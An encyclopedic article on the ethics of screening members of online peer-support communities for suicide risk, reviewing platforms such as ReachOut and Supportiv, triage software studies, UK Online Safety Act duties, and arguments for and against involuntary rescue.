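# The Ethics of Suicide-Risk Screening and Intervention in Online Peer-Support Communities

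## Peer-support communities, suicide-risk screening and the dispute

An online peer-support community is a forum, group chat or app where most of the help comes from other members rather than clinicians. Members usually write under pseudonyms, and some write about wanting to die. Operators have to decide whether to screen members for suicide risk and what to do when they find someone at risk. Some use software to scan every post, some rely on members to report one another, and many do both. A member identified as at risk may then receive a list of helplines or a home visit from the police. Researchers, moderators and members disagree about whether this screening protects members or harms them.

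### Why people with suicidal thoughts use these communities

One reason people use peer-support forums is that they don't have to wait. In Southport, the English area with the longest waits, people referred to the health service's free talking-therapy programme in 2021/22 waited an average of 229 days for a first treatment. For *Who uses mental health support forums, and why?*, Glossop, Lindroos Čermáková and colleagues (2026) surveyed 791 users of seven UK forums and interviewed 20. The interviewees valued forums because they were easy to reach and didn't require speaking aloud.

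Shared experience matters at least as much. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* reports a national survey in which 267 people had used social media to seek support for self-harm or suicide, either their own or someone else's. Their most common reasons were to find others with similar experiences, to get free and accessible help, and to ask for help without feeling like a burden.

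Anonymity saves people embarrassment, and it also matters because people who disclose suicidal thoughts often fear what the listener will do next. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* lists involuntary hospitalization as a common fear and adds that teenagers often dread a caregiver being brought in without their consent. In 2015, a moderator of the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch told a journalist for Slate's *Please Do Not Downvote Anyone Who’s Asked for Help* that some members avoid hotlines because they worry that a call will end in an intervention they did not agree to. So some members use the forum because nobody there can easily send an ambulance, and any screening system has to consider them first.

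The communities seem to help. *Impacts of using peer online forums in mental health*, a study of the same seven UK forums, found largely positive effects: members felt understood, and many coped better. It also found harm when moderators were slow, insensitive or too few, which left some members feeling unheard and others feeling responsible for keeping strangers safe. The survey reached current users, so people who had left unhappy had little chance to answer it.

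Peer-support communities differ from sites that encourage suicide, though the same people may visit both. In *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons*, Lamont-Mills, Briggs and colleagues (2026) asked a small group of at-risk Australian adults which of the two they had used. Of the 26 who answered, 12 had used both.

### Three examples

Reddit users started r/SuicideWatch in December 2008. It had more than 96,000 subscribers by August 2018 (Blue, 2018, *Males Find Specialized Support on SuicideWatch Subreddit*) and more than 516,000 members by February 2025 (*Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation*, 2025). Eight active moderators oversaw them. Over ten months in 2023 and 2024, members wrote 59,607 posts, close to 200 a day. People asking for help may say almost anything, but strict rules bar those who reply from using tough love,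 guilt-tripping or encouraging suicide.

ReachOut.com, an Australian youth mental health service, ran a forum for people aged 14 to 25. Paid staff and trained young volunteers moderated it. More than 2 million people used the forum over its 18 years. ReachOut closed it on 12 June 2025, saying that young people now form communities elsewhere (ReachOut, 2025). Much of the research on screening comes from this forum.

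The company Supportiv runs live group chats. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by current or former Supportiv employees, describes how the chats work. A user types a few words about a current struggle, software matches that user with up to four others who have similar struggles, and a trained moderator sits in on the conversation. Most users get access through an employer or a health plan, and the company collects no identifying details.

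### Suicidal ideation is not an attempt

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead but has no plan, and active when the person has intent or a plan. These definitions don't clearly cover someone who thinks about ending their life but does not intend to act. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* counts any thought of ending one's life as active. Supportiv's moderators count a user as passive if the user talks about suicide but denies wanting to act on it at that moment. The same person could therefore be classified as active in the paper and passive by the moderators.

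Clinical staff have the same trouble. In the interviews reported in *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage*, some primary-care workers took "active" to mean that the patient had a plan, others that the thoughts were recent, and others that the patient thought about killing themselves rather than only about death. The definition matters at Supportiv because the label determines who stays in the chat.

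Far more people have suicidal thoughts than attempt suicide. SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and substance use, estimates that 13.9 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million made an attempt. About six adults had serious thoughts for every one who made an attempt. Among those aged 12 to 17, the ratio was about three and a half to one (2.6 million against 738,000). These figures leave out people who passively wish to be dead but have not seriously thought about trying to kill themselves. Ideation is still among the key predictors of later attempts and deaths, which is a good reason not to ignore it. But even software that identified every adult with serious thoughts, without error, would mostly find people who make no attempt that year.

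### From post to flag to intervention

Screening has four steps. First, a member writes a post or another member files a report. Software or a person then raises a flag to mark that someone may be at risk. Next, a person or a program interprets the flag. The final step, the intervention, is whatever the community does in response.

Supportiv's screening process takes minutes. The software flags a message, and the moderator asks the user directly whether they want to kill themselves right now. If the answer is unclear, the moderator asks whether the user can commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours. A user who says yes to the first question, or who will not make the commitment, leaves the chat for a web page of crisis lines and emergency services. A user who talks about suicide but denies present intent stays in the chat.

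ReachOut's process was slower and involved more people. Its *duty of care framework* (2024) describes software that alerted staff to worrying words and phrases, and a report button for members. Moderators replied with crisis contacts and passed serious cases to a small staff group, within 24 hours. That group read the young person's earlier posts, looking for a plan or past attempts, and for friends, family and ways of coping. It then decided whether to call the emergency services.

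The two services differ in most things, but both combine software with people. In algorithmic screening, software analyses all members' posts or behaviour and estimates who may be at risk. User-driven screening relies on members to report each other. Software can pick up a post that nobody answered, whereas a member must first read the post and then have a reason to report it, whether concern or a grudge. A simpler way to cover every post is to pay people to read them. On Side by Side, the community run by the British charity Mind, staff review every post as well as anything members flag, according to Mind's *Understanding moderation on Side by Side*.

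Moderators find it harder to read every post as a community grows. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) addresses the worry that busy moderators overlook people in need. It describes software used at ReachOut that labelled each new message green, amber, red or crisis by urgency, so that moderators saw the most serious first. The software also gave moderators a to-do list of messages still waiting for a reply.

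Those colours rated messages rather than people, so a "crisis" label could mean that the author was at risk or was frightened for a friend. HealthUnlocked's *Moderating High-Risk Content*, a guide for volunteers and staff on a network of health communities, also grades posts by their content. It rates past or figurative mentions as low risk, continuing thoughts without immediate intent as medium, and imminent plans as high.

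Judging the author's risk is a different exercise and needs more data. ReachOut's staff group did it by hand when it read a young person's history. Researchers now try to automate it, sometimes before the person has mentioned suicide. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) uses what Reddit users wrote, and whom they interacted with, before they first posted in r/SuicideWatch. In a manual check of 150 such users, 87 percent had written nothing explicitly suicidal up to that point. Members who dislike having their posts graded can avoid posting about suicide, but that does not protect them from an estimate based on everything else they have written.

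### What can follow a flag

The interventions run from mild to drastic, in order of how much they take out of the member's hands.

1. A moderator replies in private. HealthUnlocked supplies a template that urges the member to talk to a doctor or another trusted professional and lists services in the member's country.
2. Software shows a list of helplines automatically, perhaps before any human has seen the post.
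3. The community removes the member from the conversation, or removes the post. Supportiv moves users it classes as active out of the chat. HealthUnlocked advises moderators to delete high-risk posts, and to ask about a site-wide ban for people who keep posting in crisis. ReachOut could pause a member's access. The usual justification is that peers cannot handle an emergency: TalkLife, a peer-support app, tells users that it is not a crisis service and that peer support may not be right for someone who feels out of control.
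4. Someone contacts a relative. For a teenager this may be the very thing that anonymity was meant to prevent.
5. Someone sends police or an ambulance to a person who has not agreed to it, which is involuntary rescue. ReachOut had a direct reporting arrangement with the New South Wales police for emergencies, and used IP and email addresses to help identify the young person.

Even a mild intervention can offend the people it is meant to help. Slate describes a message board for reclusive men where an administrator, alarmed by talk of suicide, pinned a hotline number. The members took it as an insult from people who did not understand them, and the number eventually came down.

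Anonymity also limits what a community can do. Operators can send an anonymous user a private message or a list of helplines, but to contact a relative or send an ambulance they need a name or at least an address, and many have neither. The professional forum moderators interviewed for *I Want to Be Stepping in More* often did not know who a user was, how serious the danger was or how the crisis ended. Many had the clinical training to do more, but their forums allowed them only to refer people elsewhere.

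### Four objections and three positions

In *Can x2vec Save Lives?*, Alexander Ruch (2020) combined data on where Reddit users post with data on what they write to predict who would post in r/SuicideWatch, and reported 90 percent accuracy. Ruch thought such predictions might allow early help, but also set out a short case against screening in the paper's conclusion. Flags may be inaccurate or help may be unwanted, and either could hurt the person's self-esteem. Someone already in professional care may want privacy. Screening that members have not welcomed may also destroy trust and confidentiality and make people leave, which would defeat the purpose of a support community. Ruch applied the warning to both algorithmic and user-driven systems.

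Ruch offered no data for these four objections, so they are best read as hypotheses. Better software could reduce inaccurate flags, but even an accurate flag can bring unwanted help or expose someone who is already seeing a therapist. The last case is common. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that 50.3 percent of American adults with such thoughts in 2024 had received some mental health treatment that year. For some of the others, a flag might bring the first offer of help. Lost trust can also affect members who are never flagged, including the silent readers who, by an estimate that Glossop and colleagues cite, make up about 90 percent of a forum's users.

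Three positions have emerged on these questions. The first is that communities should screen every member by default, because moderators cannot read everything and someone they miss may die. The second is that nobody should screen or rescue people who have not asked for it, because wrong flags and forced help harm people who came to escape them. The third, which adopts Ruch's condition, is that a community may screen its members only if they have accepted the system knowing what it monitors and what a flag can lead to.

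## The case for screening every member by default

Supporters of default screening argue that a member who writes about wanting to die, in a place that exists for asking for help, probably hopes somebody will answer. Whether a moderator replies can depend on how busy the forum is that evening. In the busiest week that Milne and colleagues recorded at ReachOut, ordinary members wrote 1,063 messages. Members of r/SuicideWatch, which has eight moderators, write more posts than that in a typical week. In four years of old messages, ReachOut's triage software put 382 in its most urgent category. Moderators had never replied to 74 of them, though other members or trainee moderators may have.

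Members may also want oversight. Milne and colleagues cite a 2002 study of Norwegian mental health forums whose users agreed almost unanimously that professionals should join the conversations or at least monitor safety. Those users were thinking of clinicians, though, and may have felt differently about software.

### The duty of rescue

Most people accept that someone who can prevent a death with little sacrifice ought to do it. The standard example is a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Software can scan every post in a community quite cheaply, so an operator who could use it and doesn't seems much like a passer-by who doesn't help the child.

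A swimming pool is a better comparison than a passer-by who sees a drowning child. The passer-by has already seen the child, but an operator who doesn't screen has seen nothing, and a duty to help the people you notice doesn't by itself require you to look for them. A pool owner who advertises to weak swimmers, however, ought to hire a lifeguard, because the owner invited them in. Peer-support communities likewise invite people in distress. On this view, the operator of a suicide-support forum has to watch more closely than the operator of a gardening forum where somebody happens to mention suicide.

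*Automated online suicide prevention*, a proposal posted on a discussion site for effective altruists (people who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good), extends the duty to intervene far beyond peer-support communities. Its author imagines software that searches public social-media posts for suicidal intent, identifies the writers where it can, and intervenes unasked. It might send a helpline number, message the person's relatives or alert the emergency services. The author believes these interventions do good because most suicides result from impulse, treatable illness or temporary circumstances, but admits they haven't examined that claim very critically.

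One commenter replied that most people who die by suicide had repeatedly called for help and been ignored. Neither side gave much evidence. If the commenter is right, that strengthens the case for reading members' posts, since those people lacked a reply, but not the case for sending the police.

Another commenter, who had volunteered with the helpline charity Samaritans for about 20 years, was not convinced that any available intervention reduces suicide. This is the weakest point in the argument, because a duty of rescue presupposes a rescue that works. How well it has to work depends on how much it burdens the member. A private message from a moderator is a small burden, so a modest chance of helping is probably enough to justify it, but an unwanted visit from the police needs far better evidence. Someone could therefore accept default screening and still reject involuntary rescue altogether.

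### Why not let members opt in?

Supporters of default screening argue that if members had to opt in, those at greatest risk might be the least likely to do so. Someone who feels like a burden may not want to trouble a moderator. A member who joined while well may not expect to need screening later, and one already in crisis is unlikely to look for the setting. Someone who has decided to die may refuse screening to avoid intervention.

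There is little direct evidence for these arguments, though they are plausible. The closest evidence comes from recruitment for a small trial. *An Enhanced Social Networking Intervention for Young People with Active Suicidal Ideation* (Bailey, Alvarez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2020) describes offering an online network called Affinity to patients at a youth clinic in Melbourne. Clinicians referred 46 young people whom they believed to be eligible. Of these, 23 accepted, 10 declined and the researchers could not reach the other 13. Even with a clinician's referral, the optional service reached half of the people it was for. The researchers don't report whether those who stayed out were at higher risk than those who joined, a comparison needed to support the case for default screening.

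Default screening also misses some people at risk, because software can only read what they write. *Automated online suicide prevention* cites a survey of 1,350 adolescents admitted to hospital for suicide risk. Only 36 of them had communicated their intent electronically. The share must be higher in communities where suicide is an accepted subject, but some members there will still say nothing.

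### What the law requires of operators

In the United Kingdom, the law mostly doesn't oblige operators to look for suicidal members. The Online Safety Act 2023 explicitly covers suicide, but its duties mainly concern content. Under the Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The relevant illegal content is material that intentionally encourages or assists another person's suicide. A member does not commit that offence by writing about wanting to die. Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025) tells operators to remove illegal material quickly once they know about it, train moderators to recognise it and give users an easy way to report it. None of these steps requires anyone to check whether the author of a post is safe.

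Services that children are likely to use must also shield them from legal material that promotes suicide or self-harm, or gives instructions for it. Fenwick (2026) points out that this part of the Act applies only to under-18s. Ofcom also recommends that services direct children to support if they post, share, search for or report suicide or self-harm material. This recommendation is the closest the rules come to a duty towards the person who wrote the post, and a service could probably meet it with a list of helplines.

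In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services should use software, where suitable tools exist, to proactively detect illegal suicide content and material harmful to children. This is different from screening members for suicide risk, because posts that encourage suicide differ from posts by people who are considering it, and often come from different members.

Ofcom has enforced the Act in the same way. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025), a running record of one case, lists the breaches behind a £950,000 penalty in May 2026. The forum's provider had not properly assessed the risk of illegal content, had no adequate system for preventing or removing it, and had not given users a proper way to report it or complain. Ofcom did not penalise the provider for failing to help a suicidal member. The European Audiovisual Observatory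 adds that the findings rested on content that could amount to unlawful encouragement or assistance, not merely on members discussing suicide.

An operator can also escape the duties by blocking UK users. Bennett (2026) reported in July, in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*, that Ofcom could take no further legal action against a pro-suicide forum that had blocked most UK users, although people could still get in with software that hides their location. Griffiths (2026), who directs online safety at Ofcom, explained the limit in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom can start the court process for blocking a site only while the site is in breach, and a site that blocks UK users may no longer be in breach.

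Shutting people out of a peer-support community would cut them off from help, though it may be a good result for a site that encourages suicide. Operators who want to screen every member for suicide risk will have to justify it on moral grounds, because the Act provides little support for it.

### Harm to the other members

The law concentrates on content partly because posts can harm the people who read them. Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) explains how the regulator will treat encouraging serious self-harm, which the government made a priority offence under the Act in December 2025. It cites research that links exposure to self-harm content to worse mood and, in the most serious cases, a higher likelihood of self-harm or suicidal behaviour. Repeated exposure within an online community can make self-harm seem an acceptable way of coping, and some viewers imitate what they see. Ofcom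 also accepts that most content about self-harm is legal and that some people post it to find support.

Members themselves report similar problems. *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm* (Abou Seif, John-Baptiste Bastien and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies, eight of them about online support. The most frequently reported risk was that other people's posts would trigger self-harm. Some members felt they had to post increasingly extreme material to keep getting support. Others withdrew from offline help, or felt overwhelmed by trying to support people without knowing how.

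In one reviewed study of 74 forum users, 12 said they visited intending to be triggered, and 10 percent said they had harmed themselves more since joining. Across two studies, though, between 41 and 50 percent of participants said they had harmed themselves less since joining and credited the group. People who still belong to a group are not the best judges of its effects, and the review found no trial that could settle the question.

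Abou Seif and colleagues excluded unmoderated forums from their review, although these findings are often treated as evidence about such groups. All the communities they looked at had some moderation, informal in some cases, and members still ran into these problems. Groups without moderators are presumably worse, though the review can't show by how much. The reviewers recommend that online groups have moderators, that the moderators get support themselves, and that mental health professionals moderate where possible.

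That is a good argument for having someone read the posts and for using software to flag worrying ones to them. It doesn't by itself justify estimating which members are at risk of suicide, since a moderator can remove a dangerous post without rating its author. The harm to helpers supports the rescue argument more strongly, because if the operator doesn't notice a member in danger, another member may have to deal with it alone.

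### Triage at ReachOut

The best evidence that software helps moderators notice people comes from ReachOut. Three people independently sorted 1,227 forum messages into four levels of urgency. Milne and colleagues trained the software on 947 of these messages and tested it on the other 280. The labellers agreed reasonably well but not perfectly, so the labels the software learned from were partly a matter of opinion.

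The researchers scored the software with the F-measure, which combines the share of relevant posts it found with the share of its selections that were right, and where 1 is a perfect score. The software scored 0.84 at separating posts that needed a moderator's attention from posts that didn't, but only 0.60 at picking out the urgent ones, labelled red or crisis. The first task matters more because it determines which posts reach the moderators' to-do list, while a mistake in the second only changes the order of the list.

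ReachOut launched the system in August 2016 and trained its moderators to use it that November. The researchers compared the four years before the launch with the eleven months after the training. The software labeled the posts in both periods, so the "crisis" posts in the table are those it classified as critical, and any emergency it missed appears under another label. The reply times cover only posts a moderator answered.

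| Label | Meaning | Median time to a moderator's reply, before and after | Share answered by a moderator, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Leave it to the community | 38 min → 33 min | 33.6% → 44.1% |
| Amber | Reply if the community doesn't | 2 h 9 min → 30 min | 65.2% → 60.2% |
| Red | Reply as soon as possible | 2 h 10 min → 26 min | 75.8% → 80.1% |
| Crisis | The author or someone they know is at risk of harm | 2 h 23 min → 29 min | 80.6% → 81.6% |

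Crisis posts got a reply about five times faster. Very long waits also became less common, as the range covering the middle half of reply times shrank from more than seven hours to about an hour and a quarter. A shorter wait may matter a great deal for a member in danger.

With the software's help, moderators replied sooner to the posts it classified as critical, but the share they answered hardly changed. They were already answering most of these posts. The biggest rise in replies was for green posts, which needed them least. Nearly one in five critical posts still got no reply from a moderator, which is disappointing if the main worry is that overloaded staff miss people entirely.

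It is also hard to tell how much the software sped up replies. New volunteers arrived at about the time of the training, and the number of moderators online predicted reply times better than anything else. The median reply time for crisis posts had already fallen to 47 minutes before the volunteers came, which is some evidence that the software helped. But moderators answered only 30 crisis posts in those few months, and the study had no comparison forum to show whether replies would have become faster anyway.

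Milne and colleagues are also inconsistent about crisis posts, the category that matters most. They write in the abstract that the triage system did not contribute significantly to faster replies on these posts once they accounted for how active moderators and members were, but they report in the results that it did. They consistently report that the system had no significant effect on whether a crisis post got a reply.

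Triage could even make some members less safe. Moderators who trust the list may stop looking elsewhere, which makes a post that the software underrates more likely to go unseen. ReachOut tried to prevent this by setting the software to flag too much rather than too little, and by letting ordinary members add urgent posts to the list. Milne and colleagues also warn that the fastest reply isn't always the best one, since moderators sometimes hold back so that members can help each other. After the training, moderators answered a smaller share of amber posts, probably because ReachOut had told them to step in only if the community had overlooked the post.

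### Alerts at Supportiv

Supportiv's software works much faster, and a moderator is already in the chat when it raises a flag. Shukla and colleagues analysed 169,181 chats from 2024 and reported suicidal ideation in 3.19 percent of them, but that figure seems to be a percentage of visits instead. They counted 8,929 cases of passive ideation and 5,472 of active ideation. The total is about 3.2 percent of the 449,946 visits that users made to the chats, and 8.5 percent of the number of chats.

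The software and the moderators agreed 90.3 percent of the time. But most chats contain no sign of suicidal thoughts, so by the study's counts, a program that never flagged anybody would have agreed with the moderators 91.5 percent of the time. A more informative figure is that the software flagged 87.5 percent of the cases that moderators identified, though more than half of its flags were false alarms. The 87.5 percent may be too high, because the moderators could see the alerts and so their judgement was not independent.

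In 81 percent of cases where a user turned out to have active suicidal ideation, the software raised the alarm first. Moderators asked about suicide an average of 71 seconds after the alert. They provided crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after their last question, though this time varied widely, partly because moderators and other members kept talking to the user. These responses were fast, but the study did not compare them with those of moderators working without alerts, who might have asked the same question a minute later or not at all.

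Shukla and colleagues report that moderators referred 5,472 users with active ideation to crisis care, which meant sending them to the page of crisis lines. The study doesn't report how many users contacted any of them, and the service is anonymous, so Supportiv would find it hard to learn what became of them. (Trials on Koko, another peer-support platform, have looked at what people do with such lists.)

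The researchers measured how users' emotions changed during a chat by having a language model rate each message for feelings such as despair and loneliness. Among users with passive ideation, who stayed in the conversation, depression scores fell by 26.3 percent, compared with 29.0 percent among matched users who showed no suicidal ideation. The researchers left users with active ideation out of this analysis because the referral had changed the conversation. The study therefore does not show how the most urgent flags affected the people who received them.

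These results support keeping people in the chat more than they support flagging them. Non-suicidal users who saw somebody else disclose passive ideation also improved about as much as users who hadn't. If that is right, an operator has less reason to remove a member who talks about suicide without intending to act. The study does not address active ideation, and it covers only one session at a time.

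The authors, all current or former Supportiv staff, say that independent validation would strengthen the findings. They also could not separate the effect of the software from that of the moderators. A sceptic could fairly attribute all the emotional improvement to an hour of sympathetic company, or to the way people's language softens as a conversation winds down.

### Whether members end up better off

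The two services respond quickly, and at ReachOut the software is probably part of the reason. Speed has some value in itself, since users of peer-support forums complain about slow moderators. But a reply sent in 29 minutes is not necessarily more helpful than one sent in two hours. Milne and colleagues did not measure members' wellbeing, and they recommend that future researchers survey members before and after a service introduces triage.

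The Affinity trial came closer, because Bailey and colleagues measured suicidal thoughts. The 20 participants were patients aged 16 to 25 who were in treatment for depression and had recently had suicidal thoughts. More than half had attempted suicide at some point. For about two months they could use a private network with a shared newsfeed, therapeutic comics and a forum for solving problems together. Clinicians and trained peers moderated the network.

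Affinity had far closer monitoring than an ordinary forum. Somebody on the research team read all new posts twice a day, or once a day at weekends. Software blocked posts containing words linked to suicide risk and alerted the team by text message. If a post caused concern, a moderator or researcher would phone the participant, then the two emergency contacts the participant had named, and as a last resort the emergency services. The participant's clinician was always told about the concern.

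Average scores for suicidal ideation fell from 91.5 to 75.5 on a scale that runs to 150. Of the 17 participants with complete scores, seven improved by more than measurement error could explain and two got worse. Participants rated the network 4.8 out of 5 for safety. Two participants attempted suicide during the trial and needed hospital care, and the study's doctor judged that neither attempt was related to Affinity. The doctor's judgment is quite possibly right, given how high the group's risk was, but nobody could confirm it with 20 people and no control group. All the participants were also receiving treatment, which could explain the improvement too.

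The suicidal young people in this study used a heavily monitored network and felt safe there, which lends some support to default screening. But they had agreed to the monitoring, already had clinicians and had named the people staff should call, unlike an anonymous member whom software flags without consent.

They also never discussed suicide on the newsfeed. The researchers had told them that the software would probably block such posts, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that some participants censored themselves to avoid a response from the moderators. Suicidal ideation fell, but in a network where nobody could talk about suicide, which is what brings many people to a peer-support community.

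## The case against unrequested screening and rescue

Opponents of unrequested screening expect members of any community to censor themselves if someone watches for suicidal members and can call the authorities. Some members of Affinity may have done this. Many of these opponents work in peer support, and some have been suicidal themselves. They want a suicidal person to get help, but from people who can't overrule that person.

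### Help between equals

*Defining peer support* (Penney, 2018) quotes an influential definition from the peer-support trainer Shery Mead, in which people give and receive help based on respect, shared responsibility and agreement about what is helpful. Neither person diagnoses the other or decides alone what the other needs. By that standard, a moderator who sends an ambulance against a member's wishes has stopped giving peer support, even if the decision was right.

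Mead and Hilton argue in *Crisis and Connection* that assessing risk distorts a conversation. The helper starts to worry about lawsuits and reprimands, and the person in distress starts working out how much they can say without being detained. Mead and Hilton particularly dislike the "safety contract", a promise not to harm oneself that helpers often demand from people who talk about suicide. They think its real purpose is to ease the helper's discomfort. Supportiv's moderators ask for a similar promise, the 24-hour commitment.

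In *The Problem With 988*, Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) surveyed 210 people and interviewed 26 about crisis lines in the United States, mainly the national line, 988. Its operators must ask about suicide whenever someone makes contact, and must start an emergency response, with or without consent, if they judge the danger imminent. One interviewee described the questions as a gate to get through before receiving help. Another always began by denying being a danger, even when actively suicidal, so that nobody would call the police, but then had to sound endangered enough to keep the operator's attention.

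A caller can have this problem without ever meeting a police officer. Similarly, forum members have to consider how a moderator or program will interpret each post, even if nobody ever flags them. Screening also works less well because people give calculated answers. Trans Lifeline, which campaigns against involuntary rescue, helped fund the study, and about half of the survey's respondents were trans, so these callers may be warier than most.

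Peer workers in clinical services describe a similar shift. According to EMPHN's *Power Risk and the Role of the Lived and Living Experience Workforce* (2026), an Australian discussion paper, clinicians usually keep the final say on risk, and peer workers often feel that colleagues don't value their views on suicide or safety. Opponents of screening fear that members' views will likewise count for less in online communities once operators adopt clinical rules about risk.

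But members of a moderated community are never fully equal, because moderators can already delete posts and ban people, and many members want them to. Opponents can fairly answer that a ban affects only someone's place in the forum, whereas involuntary rescue can bring police to their home. However, a moderator who reads every post but can only write back has little more power than an attentive member, so the mutuality argument counts much more heavily against involuntary rescue than against reading posts.

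### Trans Lifeline's argument

Trans Lifeline is an American phone line where trans people answer calls from other trans people. Even when a caller's life is in danger, its operators contact the authorities only if the caller asks them to, there is a credible threat to somebody else, or the law on suspected child abuse and neglect requires it.

Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* starts from what makes trans people suicidal. The main factors it lists are alienation, bad treatment by people in authority or by family, feeling like a burden, poverty, and barriers to transitioning. It then describes what an involuntary rescue can bring:

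- Police officers or hospital staff may mistreat the caller.
- A young caller's family may learn that the caller is trans, and may respond with abuse or throw the caller out.
- The ambulance or hospital bill may cost a poor caller their housing.
- A record of involuntary commitment can make it harder to get gender-affirming treatment later.

These harms closely match the causes of distress, so a rescue could leave someone with more reasons to die than before.

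Many callers who are not in immediate danger have told Trans Lifeline that they wouldn't discuss anything, even walking the dog, without a promise that nobody would call the authorities. Once they have that promise, they often go on to share more difficult thoughts. A service that keeps the power to send the police may therefore lose the ordinary conversations in which people first admit to being suicidal. Trans Lifeline's *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* similarly warns that someone whose friend calls the emergency services without consent may not tell that friend next time.

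The match between harms and causes is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show how often rescue makes people worse off or how many it keeps alive. Trans Lifeline says its approach succeeds more often but gives no figures. Its October 2015 survey of about 800 trans people is suggestive. About 70 percent had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. But about a quarter of respondents reported contact with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call, which is surprisingly high if only 30 percent had ever called a hotline, unless other people made many of the calls.

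The point about trust applies more widely than the list of harms. It depends only on callers fearing a police visit, not on how the police treat trans people, and many people who aren't trans fear such a visit too.

Emily Krebs, a researcher on the 988 study, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that ending involuntary rescue may lead to some callers' deaths but would let many more people call without fear. This is a more honest defence than claiming that rescue never works. It also makes the dispute partly about how many people each policy would help or harm, which is hard to measure because a service can count the ambulances it sends but not the people who never called.

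### Groups that agree not to call anyone

Some peer groups have a rule that no member may try to rescue another. The Wildflower Alliance, a peer-run organisation in Massachusetts, developed the "Alternatives to Suicide" approach, and groups that use it meet in person and online. The organisation's *Alternatives to Suicide* tells people that they can talk about wanting to die without anyone calling the police, and that nobody will assess them or give advice unless they ask.

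Western Mass RLC's *Alternatives to Suicide Groups Charter* (2020), which the organisation published under an earlier name, sets out the groups' rules. Facilitators have had suicidal thoughts and say so in the group. Funders and supervisors may not press them for details of who came or what anyone said. Professionals and journalists can't sit in as observers. All participants agree not to contact police, crisis services, relatives or other outsiders about what happens in the group, unless someone in it faces violence or a direct threat of violence. Because this rule binds members as well as facilitators, it excludes user-driven screening as firmly as screening by software.

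Under the charter, members are responsible "to" one another but not "for" one another's choices. This distinction is partly meant to spare helpers from feeling that they have to keep everyone else alive. It may not comfort anyone after a death in the group.

There is very little evidence on how well the groups work. The review *Lived experience peer support programs for suicide prevention* lists only early findings for them, from an internal feedback survey of attendees. People who disliked a group or stopped coming were probably less likely to answer.

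The model may also work badly on forums. A facilitator in a meeting can notice that someone has gone quiet and ask why, but a forum member may post in the middle of the night and get no answer. A promise not to call anyone is much less useful to a member who has nobody to talk to, and supporters of default screening worry most about that member.

### Guidance for moderators who have to respond

Moderators of ordinary communities need rules for the posts they do see. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators on independent social networks, urges them to be very cautious about contacting the police or emergency services, because police involvement often makes the danger worse, particularly for users who are Black, Indigenous, disabled, neurodivergent or LGBTQIA+. It advises moderators to consider other kinds of support first and direct the person to crisis services.

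IFTAS is stricter about personal details. It says moderators should never ask a user for a name, address, phone number or location in order to alert the emergency services. They may use only what the platform already shows them or what the user has already volunteered. The rule protects members from a moderator who seems to be offering sympathy but is trying to find out where they live. It might still permit what ReachOut did, since an operator already holds its members' IP and email addresses.

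In the same guidance, IFTAS recommends software from Koko that detects high-risk words and links users to free resources. So IFTAS discourages involuntary rescue but accepts algorithmic screening, which the Alternatives to Suicide groups would reject.

### Safety as something people do together

Perry, Christensen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Keeping Users Experiencing a Suicidal Crisis Safe Online* that safety on a forum comes from what people write to each other. Using a risk score, by contrast, means treating danger as a property of one person. Perry and colleagues studied 34 threads from an adult forum with professional moderators, and 56 related emails. They used conversation analysis, in which researchers infer how people understand each other from how each one responds.

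Other members usually noticed the danger before a moderator did. An experienced member would typically reply with sympathy and tag a moderator. The moderator would post a short public reply, which also showed everyone else that somebody was dealing with it, and often emailed the person at risk privately to ask whether they were safe and list crisis services. Members provided most of the warmth while moderators concentrated on practical steps. Perry and colleagues conclude that this division of labour works, and that moderators don't need to act more like counsellors.

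If they are right, a moderator can at best use a score to decide where to start a conversation. The moderator then learns more from the member's answer than from the score, and a member who expects the police has less reason to answer truthfully.

The study provides weaker evidence about whether anyone was actually safe. In one thread, a new member reported feeling low rather than suicidal, but expected the worst to return and feared not making it to an appointment on Thursday. Perry and colleagues optimistically count this as a move to safety, and the moderator withdrew. They also found their threads by searching moderators' emails, so they could not include people the moderators had overlooked. And a member who tags a moderator is alerting them to a concern. The study supports talking to members over scoring them, but not leaving them unwatched.

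### When a wish to die is competent

The objections so far have mostly concerned consequences, but some philosophers argue that even a successful rescue can wrong a person who had made a considered choice to die. Interfering with someone for their own good is paternalism. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that such interference can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

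John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. A soft paternalist can treat a suicidal crisis the same way. Someone who is drunk, panicking or in a despair that will lift by morning may not really be choosing to die, and brief interference gives them time to choose. If the wish to die proves settled and clear-headed, this reason for interfering no longer applies.

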